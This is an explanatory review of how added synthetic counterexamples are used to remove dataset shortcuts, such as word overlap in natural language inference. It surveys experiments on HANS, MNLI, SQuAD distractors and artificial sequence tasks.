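# Synthetic Data Augmentation Against Dataset Shortcuts, and Why More Added Data Often Stops Helping

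## What dataset shortcuts are, and how added examples are meant to remove them

A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct label in a training set but not in the task the training set is meant to teach. Machine learning models often learn the shortcut instead of the task, and then fail on examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. A common remedy is to add artificial examples of this kind to the training set.

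In natural language inference (NLI), a model must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", since the lawyer may never have returned the visit. But every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model that only checks for this overlap will conclude that the hypothesis follows. Word overlap is the shortcut here, while the intended feature, the property that determines the correct label, is who visited whom. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the test set that contains this pair, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to expose models that work this way.

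The overlap rule comes from how people made the training data. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, an NLI training set of 433,000 sentence pairs used in many of the experiments on this remedy. Each paid crowdworker received a sentence, the premise, from a source such as a telephone transcript or a government report, and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the premise (entailment), one that had to be false (contradiction) and one that might be either (neutral). Reusing the premise's words is an easy way to write a true sentence, and Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suspect in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that many workers did so. Workers could also easily write a false sentence by adding "no" or "never", which gives MNLI a second shortcut,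 from negation words to the label contradiction.

To train a model on MNLI, researchers usually start with a pretrained model such as BERT, a neural network that has already learned a good deal about English by predicting missing words in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on the labelled pairs.

### Telling a shortcut from the task

An ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. A network can sort these images by shape or by position, and either rule correctly classifies every training image and every test image that follows the same pattern. Finding out which rule the network uses requires an image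 that breaks the pattern, such as one with a star in a moon's corner.

Shape is the right rule only because of the task people chose, not because of anything in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. The background is the shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird, but the bird would be the shortcut if the task were to classify habitats. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, like this one, from those that only the sampling created, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear on every waterbird picture.

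Usage of "shortcut" varies, and the survey applies the term only when a model relies on the feature. A dataset can contain a misleading correlation that does no damage. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) argue that the damage comes only when the misleading feature is easier to learn than the intended one. For example, if every digit in a set of images has its own colour, a model meant to recognise digits may rely on colour instead, but a model meant to recognise colours is unlikely to rely on the digits, because colour is easier to learn.

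Nam and colleagues also divide test examples into two subsets, and most of the evidence relies on this division. The shortcut gives the right answer on the aligned subset and the wrong answer on the conflict subset, which includes the doctors and the lawyer. A training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer is a counterexample. Papers also use the terms "biased", "minority" and "anti-shortcut" examples, not always consistently.

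A finer division makes a separate group for each combination of label and shortcut value. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) splits MNLI this way into six groups, using its three labels and whether a negation word is present. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, and it can be very low even when average accuracy is high. In the paper's training split of 206,175 examples, the smallest group (entailment with a negation word) has 1,521, or about 0.7 per cent. On a test set with the same proportions, a model could get every example in that group wrong and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

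### Why training rewards the shortcut

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to lower its average error over the training set. McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and found 2,158 that agree with the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. The contradicting pairs make up less than 0.1% of the 392,702 training examples, so getting all of them wrong barely raises the average error.

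The usual error measure, cross-entropy, makes this worse. For a task with two labels, it assigns each example the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is large and positive when the model is confidently right and large and negative when it is confidently wrong. An example's influence on training scales with the steepness of this curve, 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. So once a model can use a shortcut to classify the aligned examples correctly and confidently, those examples nearly stop contributing to training, even though they also contain the intended feature and could have helped the model learn it.

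An earlier paper had named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that it occurs in the simplified case of a very wide network, treated as linear in its parameters, with two labels and two features whose learning interacts. If s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two features in the data, with s₁ the larger, and z₂ is how strongly the trained model responds to the weaker feature, then dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0. This means that strengthening the dominant feature lowers the model's response to the weaker one, even when the weaker one is itself unchanged.

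The same formula explains why counterexamples are expected to help. Where the shortcut gives a confidently wrong answer, say at a margin of −5, the pull is about 0.99, roughly 150 times that of an aligned example at +5, so a small number of counterexamples can exert a large pull. But the model can get these examples right without giving up the shortcut. Of the 261 contradicting pairs in MNLI, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule. A large network can also simply memorise the exceptions. Either way, once the model answers the counterexamples confidently, their pull fades too, and more of the same kind will add little.

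Collecting more data from the same source does not help much, because the larger sample has the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts. So the added examples have to differ from the original data in a chosen way.

### The remedy in four steps

To remove a shortcut with added examples, someone has to identify it, generate examples that break it, label them correctly, and retrain the model. A mistake in an early step carries through to the retrained model.

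Identification is the least mechanical of the four. A quick first check for NLI is to train a model on the hypotheses alone: if it beats guessing, the hypotheses must be leaking the label. To find out which words leak it, Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, scores every two-word phrase w against every label l:

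score(w, l) = log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The first factor is higher for phrases that are common with that label, and the second is higher for phrases that make the label more likely. In SNLI, an older NLI dataset built on image captions, "nobody is" appears with the label "contradiction" 1,784 times and practically never with another label, and it scores 8.26. "In the" appears with the same label 33,127 times, but only 42 per cent of its appearances have that label, not far above the one in three expected by chance, and it scores about 2.4. In a newer approach, *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of unlabelled training text and proposes suspicious patterns, each with a small piece of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern.

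Such tools produce candidate shortcuts, and a person usually still has to decide which are illegitimate. Missing a shortcut is the more serious failure, because researchers can break only the shortcuts they know about. Coverage, the share of a dataset's shortcuts that the added or edited examples break, may therefore be far from complete without anyone noticing.

Generated examples can weaken the link between a shortcut and a label by changing either one. A counterfactual edit makes a small change to an existing example that changes its correct label but keeps the shortcut. Román Jaimes keeps the hypothesis fixed, including the suspicious phrase, and has a language model alter the premise until a different label is correct. The phrase then occurs with both labels and, within the edited pairs, predicts neither. A label-preserving edit changes the suspected shortcut but keeps the label, for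 instance by pasting a waterbird onto a forest background.

Generated examples can introduce a new shortcut. If every added pair has full word overlap, the label non-entailment and the same stiff sentence pattern, a model can learn to predict non-entailment when full overlap occurs in that pattern and keep relying on overlap everywhere else. HANS guards against the simplest version of this problem by using equal numbers of templates that support and contradict each rule.

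Labelling can go wrong even when a rule produces the examples. Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object of sentences and assumed that the swapped sentence no longer followed from the original. That is safe for most verbs but not, as they acknowledge, for "The buyer met the seller", because the seller then very likely met the buyer. Examples from a language model also need checking, because the model may not have made the requested change. Román Jaimes passes each one to a panel of language models and discards it unless the panel is unanimous. That filter is strict, but one of the judges is the same model that wrote the examples, and it may well miss its own mistakes.

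Retraining then has to balance old data against new. If there are too few counterexamples, the original correlation still dominates training. Training on the new examples alone risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier data. Min and colleagues add their examples to the whole of MNLI and fine-tune once. Román Jaimes instead continues training an already trained model. Each pass mixes the 29,262 examples of the contrast set (half original, half edited) with an equal number newly sampled from the original data.

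How many examples this step needs depends partly on what the pretrained model already represents. Min and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. BERT may already represent who did what to whom but not use that information for NLI. In that case, a few examples of one construction should get it to use the information and improve its performance on other constructions too. If BERT instead lacks the information, each construction needs its own, larger set of examples.

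Retraining is also not always possible. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) observe that large language models can still exploit shortcuts, and that most existing remedies require labelled training data, access to the model's weights and a lot of computation. Their method does not change the model. For each question, a second model writes versions in which the shortcut takes other values, and the method takes a weighted average of the answers.

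### Where the examples come from, and what "natural" means

Templates are the most controlled source of added examples, but the examples they produce are monotonous. A template for HANS might read "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", with a list of words for each slot. One template can generate as many examples as needed. McCoy and colleagues chose words so that every combination is plausible. Otherwise, a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" without using the premise.

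Rewriting sentences from an existing corpus, as Min and colleagues do, adds real vocabulary and variety, but mechanical rewrites can produce sentences that don't make sense. Human editors can make small, sensible changes and judge the new label at the same time, so several studies pay crowdworkers to make counterfactual edits, though the cost limits how many they can collect. Generative models could come close to human editing for about what it costs to run a program. For images, the equivalent methods are pasting objects onto new backgrounds or having a generative model repaint part of the picture.

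People often rank these sources by how "natural" the results are, and the word covers three separate properties.

Swapping a sentence's subject and object can make it unnatural. For example, "The carriage made a lot of noise" becomes "A lot of noise made the carriage". No one would write that, but it is still correctly labeled as not implied by the original.

The second property is a correct label, which can be missing even when the text is fine. In the buyer and seller example, both sentences are fluent and either could come from a newspaper, but the label is doubtful.

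The third is resemblance to real data, meaning the text or images the model will be used on. "The lawyer visited the doctors" is good English with a clear label, but it looks nothing like a telephone transcript. Language models can also produce unrealistic examples, though in more elaborate prose. One of Román Jaimes's edited captions describes a long-haired dog that "swims underwater to catch a red and green toy", which is grammatical but unlikely to appear in a photograph.

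Replacing templates with text from a language model usually changes both fluency and resemblance, and often label accuracy too. If the results improve, the comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible.

### What to measure

A model can score 100 per cent on the conflict subset of HANS by answering "does not follow" whenever the overlap is complete, without having learned anything about who visited whom. It would score zero on the aligned subset, while the original overlap rule would get the opposite scores. Because HANS is half aligned and half conflict, both rules average exactly 50 per cent, so accuracy on the aligned subset needs to be reported separately. Some studies also use pairs made of an original example and its edited version, and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both right.

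Accuracy on the ordinary test set shows whether the added examples have made the model worse elsewhere, including through forgetting. A small drop is ambiguous because the old model got some of its answers right by using the shortcut. A model that has stopped using it may score slightly lower on data that still contain the correlation.

The last measurement is transfer, which is improvement on conflict examples of a kind that the augmentation did not contain. Tests of transfer vary in how much they differ from the added data. New sentences from a template already in the training set are a weak test, because a model can learn the template. McCoy and colleagues withhold whole sentence types from the added data and test on those. They also test on a separate dataset of comparisons, where a premise might state that a cat is not nastier than a dog and the hypothesis reverses the two animals. That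 dataset has the same overlap shortcut as HANS but different vocabulary and sentence types. A still more distant test uses conflict examples for a different shortcut in the same training data, such as negation, which examples aimed at word overlap may not affect.

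## Experiments that add rule-generated examples to language tasks

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups wrote rules to generate counterexamples for language tasks and retrained models on them. Those models, including BERT, are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, and large language models need to be tested separately. The experiments still matter because they tested transfer, and because one of them measured how few counterexamples are needed to change a model's behaviour.

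### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

In reading comprehension, a model receives a paragraph and a question and must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. In SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 such questions about Wikipedia articles, the answer usually appears in a sentence worded like the question, which gives models a shortcut. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, made this shortcut unreliable by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it.

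Their program, AddSent, first changes the question by replacing names with similar names and adjectives with their opposites. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", ABC becomes NBC and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The program then takes a fake answer of a suitable type from a fixed list, here "Central Park", and uses about 50 grammatical rules to combine it with the changed question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." For the test set, crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the sentence was added to the end of the paragraph.

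Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well an answer's words match those of the correct answer. With one randomly chosen distractor per question, human readers' scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2, while those of BiDAF, one of the neural networks in the study, fell from 75.5 to 45.7. On a harsher version of the test, which uses whichever of up to five distractors lowers the model's score most, BiDAF scored 34.3.

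They then retrained BiDAF from scratch on the original training examples together with altered copies, each containing one generated distractor. They left the distractors' grammar uncorrected because correcting it for the whole training set would have cost too much. On the harsher test, the retrained model scored 70.4, compared with 34.8 for a control trained only on the original data. On ordinary questions, it scored 75.1, compared with 75.8 for the control.

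Almost all of the improvement disappeared when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used a new list of fake answers, in which the fake person was Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The retrained model scored 39.2 and the control 34.3. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. In the altered training examples, the last sentence never contained the answer, so the model could identify a distractor by its position without comparing its meaning with the question.

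Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues from the added data. They inserted each distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drew the fake answer from all the SQuAD answers of the same type. On the changed test that the retrained BiDAF had failed, a newer model scored 42.0 without distractor training, 46.9 with AddSent's fixed distractors and 77.1 with the varied ones. Both sets of distractor examples made up 20 per cent of the training data, so the gain came from the variety of the distractors.

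The position of the distractors mattered most. A model trained only with distractors at the end of the paragraph scored 79.5 when the test also put them at the end and 52.0 when it put them at the start. With random placement in training, the scores were 76.3 and 77.4. Training with a fixed list of fake answers lowered the score by only about four points when the test used a different list.

This is good evidence for variety, but Wang and Bansal varied exactly the two details that the changed test alters. A distractor that differed in some other way might still have misled the model. Even on AddSent, the model still scored 6.5 points lower than on ordinary questions. Wang and Bansal suspected that it recognised antonyms poorly, so they gave it an explicit signal for synonyms and antonyms. That added about two points, with or without distractor training, so most of the remaining gap had some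 other cause.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model can fail a challenge set, a test set built to expose a weakness, because its training data lacked the relevant examples or because the model cannot learn what they require. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed distinguishing these causes by taking a model already trained on the original data, training it further on at most 1,000 challenge examples, and then testing it on both the challenge set and the original test set.

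They describe three possible outcomes. If the model now does well on both test sets, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If the score on the original test set falls, whether or not the challenge score improves, the two datasets conflict systematically, for instance in how often each label occurs.

For two of the six challenge sets they tried, the model did well on both the challenge test and the original test. One set adds the empty phrase "and true is true" to an MNLI hypothesis, which lowers the word overlap without changing the label. The other adds "and false is not true", which brings in a negation word. With 100 such examples, less than 0.03 per cent of the size of MNLI, a recurrent network called ESIM closed over 90 per cent of the gap between its challenge score and its original score. This is less impressive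 than it looks because the added phrase is always the same, so ESIM could have closed the gap by learning to ignore it, much as BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence.

Further training made little difference on challenge examples with spelling errors or with empty phrases added to the premise. A version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better on the misspellings, so the problem went beyond how the network represents words. On the padded premises, ESIM had lost only 2.5 points before this training, so there was little room to improve.

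On a set of numerical problems, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but lost a substantial part of its accuracy on MNLI. It probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples, and the challenge set had a shortcut that was much easier than the task. Liu and colleagues found that three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" correctly label 82 per cent of the problems. If neither sentence contains either phrase, the rules predict contradiction. If the hypothesis contains one, they predict neutral, and in all remaining cases they predict entailment.

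AddSent's distractors also produced a trade-off. Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 of them closed more than 60 per cent of its gap but lowered its score on ordinary questions by 7 per cent. Jia and Liang had used far more distractors and lost less than a point on ordinary questions. They had trained from scratch on old and new data together, whereas Liu and colleagues continued training on the challenge examples alone, so forgetting may explain much of the difference. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on NLI with tables as premises. After training on 100 to 300 altered examples, the model did better on altered test examples and worse on the original ones.

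A more basic weakness of inoculation is that a model may succeed on new examples from the same challenge set only because it has learned that set. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, examined this by varying the training and test examples separately. They built templates from MNLI sentences, paid crowdworkers to fill the slots, and used the resulting examples to fine-tune a BERT model already trained on MNLI.

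One of Rozen and colleagues' datasets tests reasoning about numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2, but it did not last less than 5. BERT seemed to master these problems after about 10,000 examples, which would point to a gap in MNLI by Liu and colleagues' criteria. Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new examples in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 stayed below 70 per cent even after 20,000 examples, and seemed to have stopped improving. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers. If so, adding more examples from the same range could hardly help with other numbers.

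Their other dataset concerns grammar, with pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before the extra training, BERT labelled nearly all the implied hypotheses correctly but only 2 per cent of the contradictory ones, as expected from a model that relies on word overlap. After training on 4,000 examples, it got about 90 per cent of the contradictory ones right, and it also did well on verbs absent from those examples. It generalised less well across sentence structures. Training on short, simple sentences transferred poorly to long, deeply nested ones, while training on complex sentences worked for both. The extra training also lowered accuracy on MNLI, by about 2 per cent for the grammar examples and by up to 6.5 per cent for the larger set of numerical examples.

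### Thirty thousand HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues added examples modelled on HANS to the whole of MNLI. HANS covers three versions of the overlap shortcut. In the broadest, a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. A narrower version requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" wrongly implies "The actor danced". The narrowest requires the hypothesis to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" wrongly implies "The artist slept". For each version, HANS has five sentence types where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, thirty in all.

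MNLI also contains few examples that contradict the two narrower rules. The rule about unbroken stretches has 1,274 supporting examples and 72 contradicting ones, and the rule about grammatical units has 1,004 and 58. After training on MNLI alone, BERT scored 84 per cent on the MNLI test set but 16, 4 and 16 per cent on the conflict subsets of the three rules.

McCoy and colleagues then generated 30,000 new examples of the same thirty types, equal in number to about 8 per cent of MNLI's training set, and retrained BERT and three other models on MNLI plus these examples. BERT now scored 100 per cent on every part of HANS, both aligned and conflict, and its accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent.

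The clear failure was Decomposable Attention, a model that matches words between the two sentences but receives no information about their order, so counterexamples could not teach it to use word order. It reached only 26 per cent on the conflict subset of the broadest rule, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4 to 66.0 per cent.

Every sentence type in the test also appeared in training, so BERT may have achieved its perfect score by memorising the thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore retrained the models five more times, each time leaving six of the thirty types out of the added data and testing on those six. On the fifteen conflict types, BERT's accuracy averaged 56 per cent when the type was left out, compared with 12 per cent before augmentation and 100 per cent when the type was included. Much of the improvement transferred, but very unevenly. Accuracy rose from 0 to 100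 per cent on subject and object swaps, and from 18 to 84 per cent on relative clauses. It rose only from 0 to 7 per cent on sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced", which does not imply that the senators paid in the office.

An incomplete set of added examples can do harm. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies that the tourists supported the authors, and BERT labelled all passive pairs of this kind correctly before augmentation. When McCoy and colleagues left such pairs out of the added data, BERT's accuracy on them dropped to 0 per cent. The added data still contained passive premises paired with hypotheses that do not follow from them, so BERT had probably learned that nothing follows from a passive premise.

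Another run did the reverse, adding the entailed passives to the training data and withholding the non-entailed ones. BERT then scored 0 per cent on the non-entailed ones. In each run, the added passives all had the same label, and BERT's answers matched a new shortcut of giving every passive that label. Accuracy also fell on other types. The average across the fifteen aligned types dropped from 97 per cent before augmentation to 73 per cent when the tested type was withheld.

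The external test of comparisons between animals also gave a mixed result. After the full augmentation, accuracy on conflict pairs rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short pairs, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones. McCoy and colleagues attributed the difference to length, since most HANS sentences are short. BERT kept its perfect score on the aligned pairs in this test, unlike in the test of passives.

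### Swapping subjects and objects

McCoy and colleagues added thirty thousand examples but did not establish how many a model needs. Min and colleagues tried sets of 101, 405 and 1,215, which they made from MNLI sentences instead of templates like those in HANS. They chose sentences with a transitive verb and full noun phrases as subject and object. They excluded the telephone transcripts because automatic grammatical analysis was less reliable on them. In their most successful method, a hypothesis from MNLI such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the new premise. The same sentence with its subject and object swapped became the new hypothesis, labeled as not following from the premise.

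BERT's accuracy on HANS can vary a good deal between training runs, even when its accuracy on MNLI does not. Min and colleagues therefore used this method to train it fifteen times at each size and compared the average accuracies with those of 100 runs without added data. The table gives these averages in per cent.

| Test examples | None added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conflict subset, broadest overlap rule | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
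| Of these: subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these: prepositional phrases | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Of these: relative clauses | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Of these: conjunctions | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Of these: passives | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| Conflict subset, unbroken stretches | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Conflict subset, grammatical units | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Aligned subset, broadest overlap rule | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
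| MNLI | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

With 405 added examples, about 0.1 per cent of the size of MNLI, BERT got every swapped sentence right, and its accuracy on the conflict subset of the broadest rule rose from 28 to 71 per cent. Tripling the number of examples couldn't improve accuracy on the swapped sentences, and it raised accuracy on the conflict subset by only two more points. Accuracy on conjunctions rose by a further 12 points, but it fell on passives and on both narrower rules. Min and colleagues tried only three sizes, so the levelling off could have begun anywhere between 101 and 405 examples, and they suggest testing more sizes. They also note that their method works on any collection of text, so much larger sets are possible, though these results don't show whether those would help.

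Some of the added examples had unnatural sentences or wrong labels. BERT still reached 100 per cent on swapped sentences in HANS, which have different vocabulary and come from templates, and it lost no accuracy on MNLI. The improvement therefore did not require natural wording or perfect labels. Cleaner examples might have worked better still, but Min and colleagues did not test this.

### Knowledge that BERT had but did not use

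Min and colleagues designed the experiment to decide between two explanations of BERT's failure. The "Missed Connection Hypothesis" is that BERT knows who did what to whom but does not use that knowledge for NLI, and the "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis" is that it lacks the knowledge. A few examples of one construction should help with others only if the first hypothesis is correct.

The results for relative clauses support the first explanation. No added example was designed to teach BERT that "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not imply "The banker called the tourists", yet accuracy on such pairs rose from 33 to 83 per cent. Accuracy on sentences with prepositional phrases improved by a similar amount. Memorising swapped sentences is unlikely to explain these gains.

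BERT's failure on passives looks more like missing knowledge. Even with 1,215 swaps, accuracy on the non-entailed passives was only 13 per cent, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have to learn this construction separately, from many more examples. The HANS-like augmentation fits that suggestion, because McCoy and colleagues included thousands of passives with both labels and BERT then got all of them right. But a model can fail to transfer for reasons other than missing knowledge, and the experiment did not examine BERT's internal representations directly.

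Min and colleagues also tried adding passives. For each source sentence, they generated a passive version with the same meaning, labelled as following from the original, and another with the roles reversed, labelled as not following. This helped much less than the swaps. With 1,215 examples, accuracy was 31 per cent on the conflict subset, hardly better than with no added data, and 1 per cent on the non-entailed passives. They suspect that BERT learned to use word order only when a marker such as "by" was present. Another possible reason is that the added pairs go from an active premise to a passive hypothesis, the reverse of the pairs in HANS.

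The choice of premise also made a large difference. In one variant, Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise, "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection", and paired it with the swapped hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". With 1,215 of these examples, accuracy on the conflict subset reached 44 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the better method. With 101 examples it was 7 per cent, below the 28 per cent reached without augmentation. A likely reason is that the hypothesis in these pairs often contains a word that is not in the premise, so a model can learn to reject them and still accept every hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise.

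As a control, they shuffled the words of both the premise and the hypothesis and attached a random label. This tested whether it might be enough for BERT to learn that nothing reliable follows when word order is missing. Accuracy was no better than the unaugmented model's, at 26, 19 and 35 per cent for the three sizes. The examples that helped were those in which changing the word order changed the answer.

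### The cost on the aligned subset

The added swaps all had the same label, so they also pushed BERT towards answering "does not follow" more often in general. Its accuracy on the aligned subset of the broadest rule, where the hypothesis does follow, fell from 96 to 77 per cent. On aligned passives, it fell from 100 to 67 per cent.

Part of the 45-point gain on the conflict subset therefore comes from a shift in which answer the model tends to give. With the conflict and aligned subsets of the broadest rule weighted equally, accuracy rose only from 62 to 75 per cent. Across all of HANS, including the two narrower rules, it rose from 57 to 62 per cent.

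Min and colleagues take a more favourable view of the aligned result. Because accuracy was now similar on the two subsets of the broadest rule, they conclude that BERT had stopped using the overlap heuristic. The similarity does suggest that overlap no longer determined the answer, but it does not mean that BERT had learned the grammar, since it was now wrong about a quarter of the time on both subsets.

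Combining swaps with passives gave a better balance between conflict and aligned accuracy. With 405 examples, on average half swaps and half passives, conflict accuracy was 64 per cent and aligned accuracy 92 per cent, an average of 78. This average was slightly higher than with swaps alone at any size, and overall accuracy on HANS was also higher, at 65 per cent. Some of the passives do follow from their premises, so the added examples with full overlap no longer all had the same label. This may explain why accuracy on the aligned subset fell less, although Min and colleagues ran this version only five times per size and did not test the explanation.

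### Behaviour changes well before the data balance

It is natural to suppose that a model will keep using a shortcut until the training data stop supporting it. The counts from McCoy and colleagues allow a rough check. Of the 2,419 MNLI examples in which the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, 2,158 have the label entailment:

2,158 / (2,158 + 261) = 89 per cent

Adding n counterexamples changes this share to 2,158 / (2,419 + n), which is 86 per cent after 101 counterexamples, 76 per cent after 405 and 59 per cent after 1,215. An even balance would take 1,897 counterexamples. Without the 133 contradicting examples that a rule about negation can explain, the share starts at 94 per cent and falls to 80 per cent after 405 counterexamples and 62 per cent after 1,215.

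These figures are only illustrative. They assume that every swap has full overlap, which is not quite true when the verb changes form, as from "contains" to "contain". Min and colleagues also report an MNLI training set of 297,000 examples, smaller than the one McCoy and colleagues used for their counts. Scaling the counts down to match puts entailment at 73 per cent after 405 swaps and 54 per cent after 1,215, so it stays in the majority throughout.

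Given these numbers, a model that could detect only word overlap would do best by continuing to answer "entailment" every time. Yet with 405 swaps, BERT rejected every swapped sentence in HANS. It must have found something that separates the 405 from the 2,158, and since the HANS sentences share neither vocabulary nor style with the added ones, that something is most plausibly word order. Examples that a model gets confidently wrong affect training strongly but briefly, which helps to explain both why so few were enough and why 810 more added little.

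In the HANS-like augmentation, by contrast, the data were nearly balanced. Half of the 30,000 added examples support the overlap rule and half contradict it, which brings the share of entailment among overlapping pairs to about 53 per cent. BERT still scored 0 per cent on some of the sentence types that McCoy and colleagues withheld. Evidently, a model's behaviour can change without an even balance over the whole dataset. Such a balance also doesn't guarantee transfer, because a model can still learn an imbalance within a particular type of sentence. Measuring the balance among overlapping pairs also doesn't show whether training needs feature-only examples, which contain the intended feature without the shortcut. That question is easier to study in artificial tasks.

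The fast change may also depend on pretraining. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, tested recurrent networks that, unlike BERT, had not been pretrained on whole sentences. They added between 500 and 50,000 examples by repeating MNLI examples that go against a shortcut. In separate runs, they added synthetic examples with meaningless phrases at the end of the hypothesis. Even with a large amount of added data, both methods only slightly reduced the networks' reliance on word overlap and negation words. One possible reason is that these networks had less grammatical knowledge to draw on. Another is that repeating an example gives it more weight but adds no variety. The experiments differ from those on BERT in too many ways to determine which matters more.

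All these rule-based methods are limited too, because they require knowing the shortcut in advance. Balancing the examples that contain "not" doesn't address the shortcut involving "also", which leads models to predict neutral. Zhou and Bansal consider it impractical to find and balance every such word in a dataset.

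## Artificial tasks in which the shortcut is fully controlled

In an artificial task, the experimenter invents the rule that determines the label, picks a shortcut, and sets how often the two occur together and how hard each is to detect. Researchers don't have this control over a natural dataset such as MNLI. McCoy and colleagues could count the MNLI pairs with full word overlap because a short program can detect overlap, but no program can count the pairs that a model must solve by working out who did what to whom. Researchers also can't make that feature easier or harder to detect without changing the rest of the dataset. Because artificial tasks are much simpler than language, they are more useful for studying how added examples can fail than for estimating how often they do.

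### Two kinds of counterexample

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to label sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The label depended only on the intended feature, which was one of four properties, such as the same number appearing twice in a row. The test sequences used different numbers from the training sequences, so a network could not succeed by memorising particular pairs.

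These sequences, shortened to five numbers, show the four possible combinations when the intended feature is an adjacent duplicate:

| Sequence | Contains a 2 | Adjacent duplicate | Correct label | Type |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| 11 12 2 2 4 | yes | yes | 1 | both features |
| 11 12 9 7 4 | no | no | 0 | neither feature |
| 11 12 2 9 4 | yes | no | 0 | shortcut-only |
| 11 12 9 9 4 | no | yes | 1 | feature-only |

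The base training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so a network could label all of them correctly by looking for a 2. The other two types are counterexamples to that rule. Shortcut-only sequences contain a 2 but are labeled 0, and feature-only sequences have no 2 but are labeled 1.

In NLI, Min and colleagues' swapped sentences are shortcut-only examples, because the premise and hypothesis share words but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. A feature-only example would be a hypothesis that follows from the premise but uses different words. Jha and colleagues point out that shortcut-only examples are easy to produce with templates, while feature-only examples probably need human writers, and that most augmentation work had added only the shortcut-only kind.

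They added 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples of each kind, in all 100 combinations. With four intended features and three training runs each, this gave 1,200 models, of which 1,191 finished. They measured accuracy separately on 10,000 test sequences of each type.

### Measuring how hard a feature is to detect

To rank the four intended features by difficulty, Jha and colleagues used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the sequences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same model on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block more briefly. The total cost is

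L = Σ −log₂ p(yₙ)

where p(yₙ) is the probability that the current model gives to the correct label of example n. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a coin flip costs one bit. If a feature is easy to detect, the model soon predicts it well and the later labels are nearly free.

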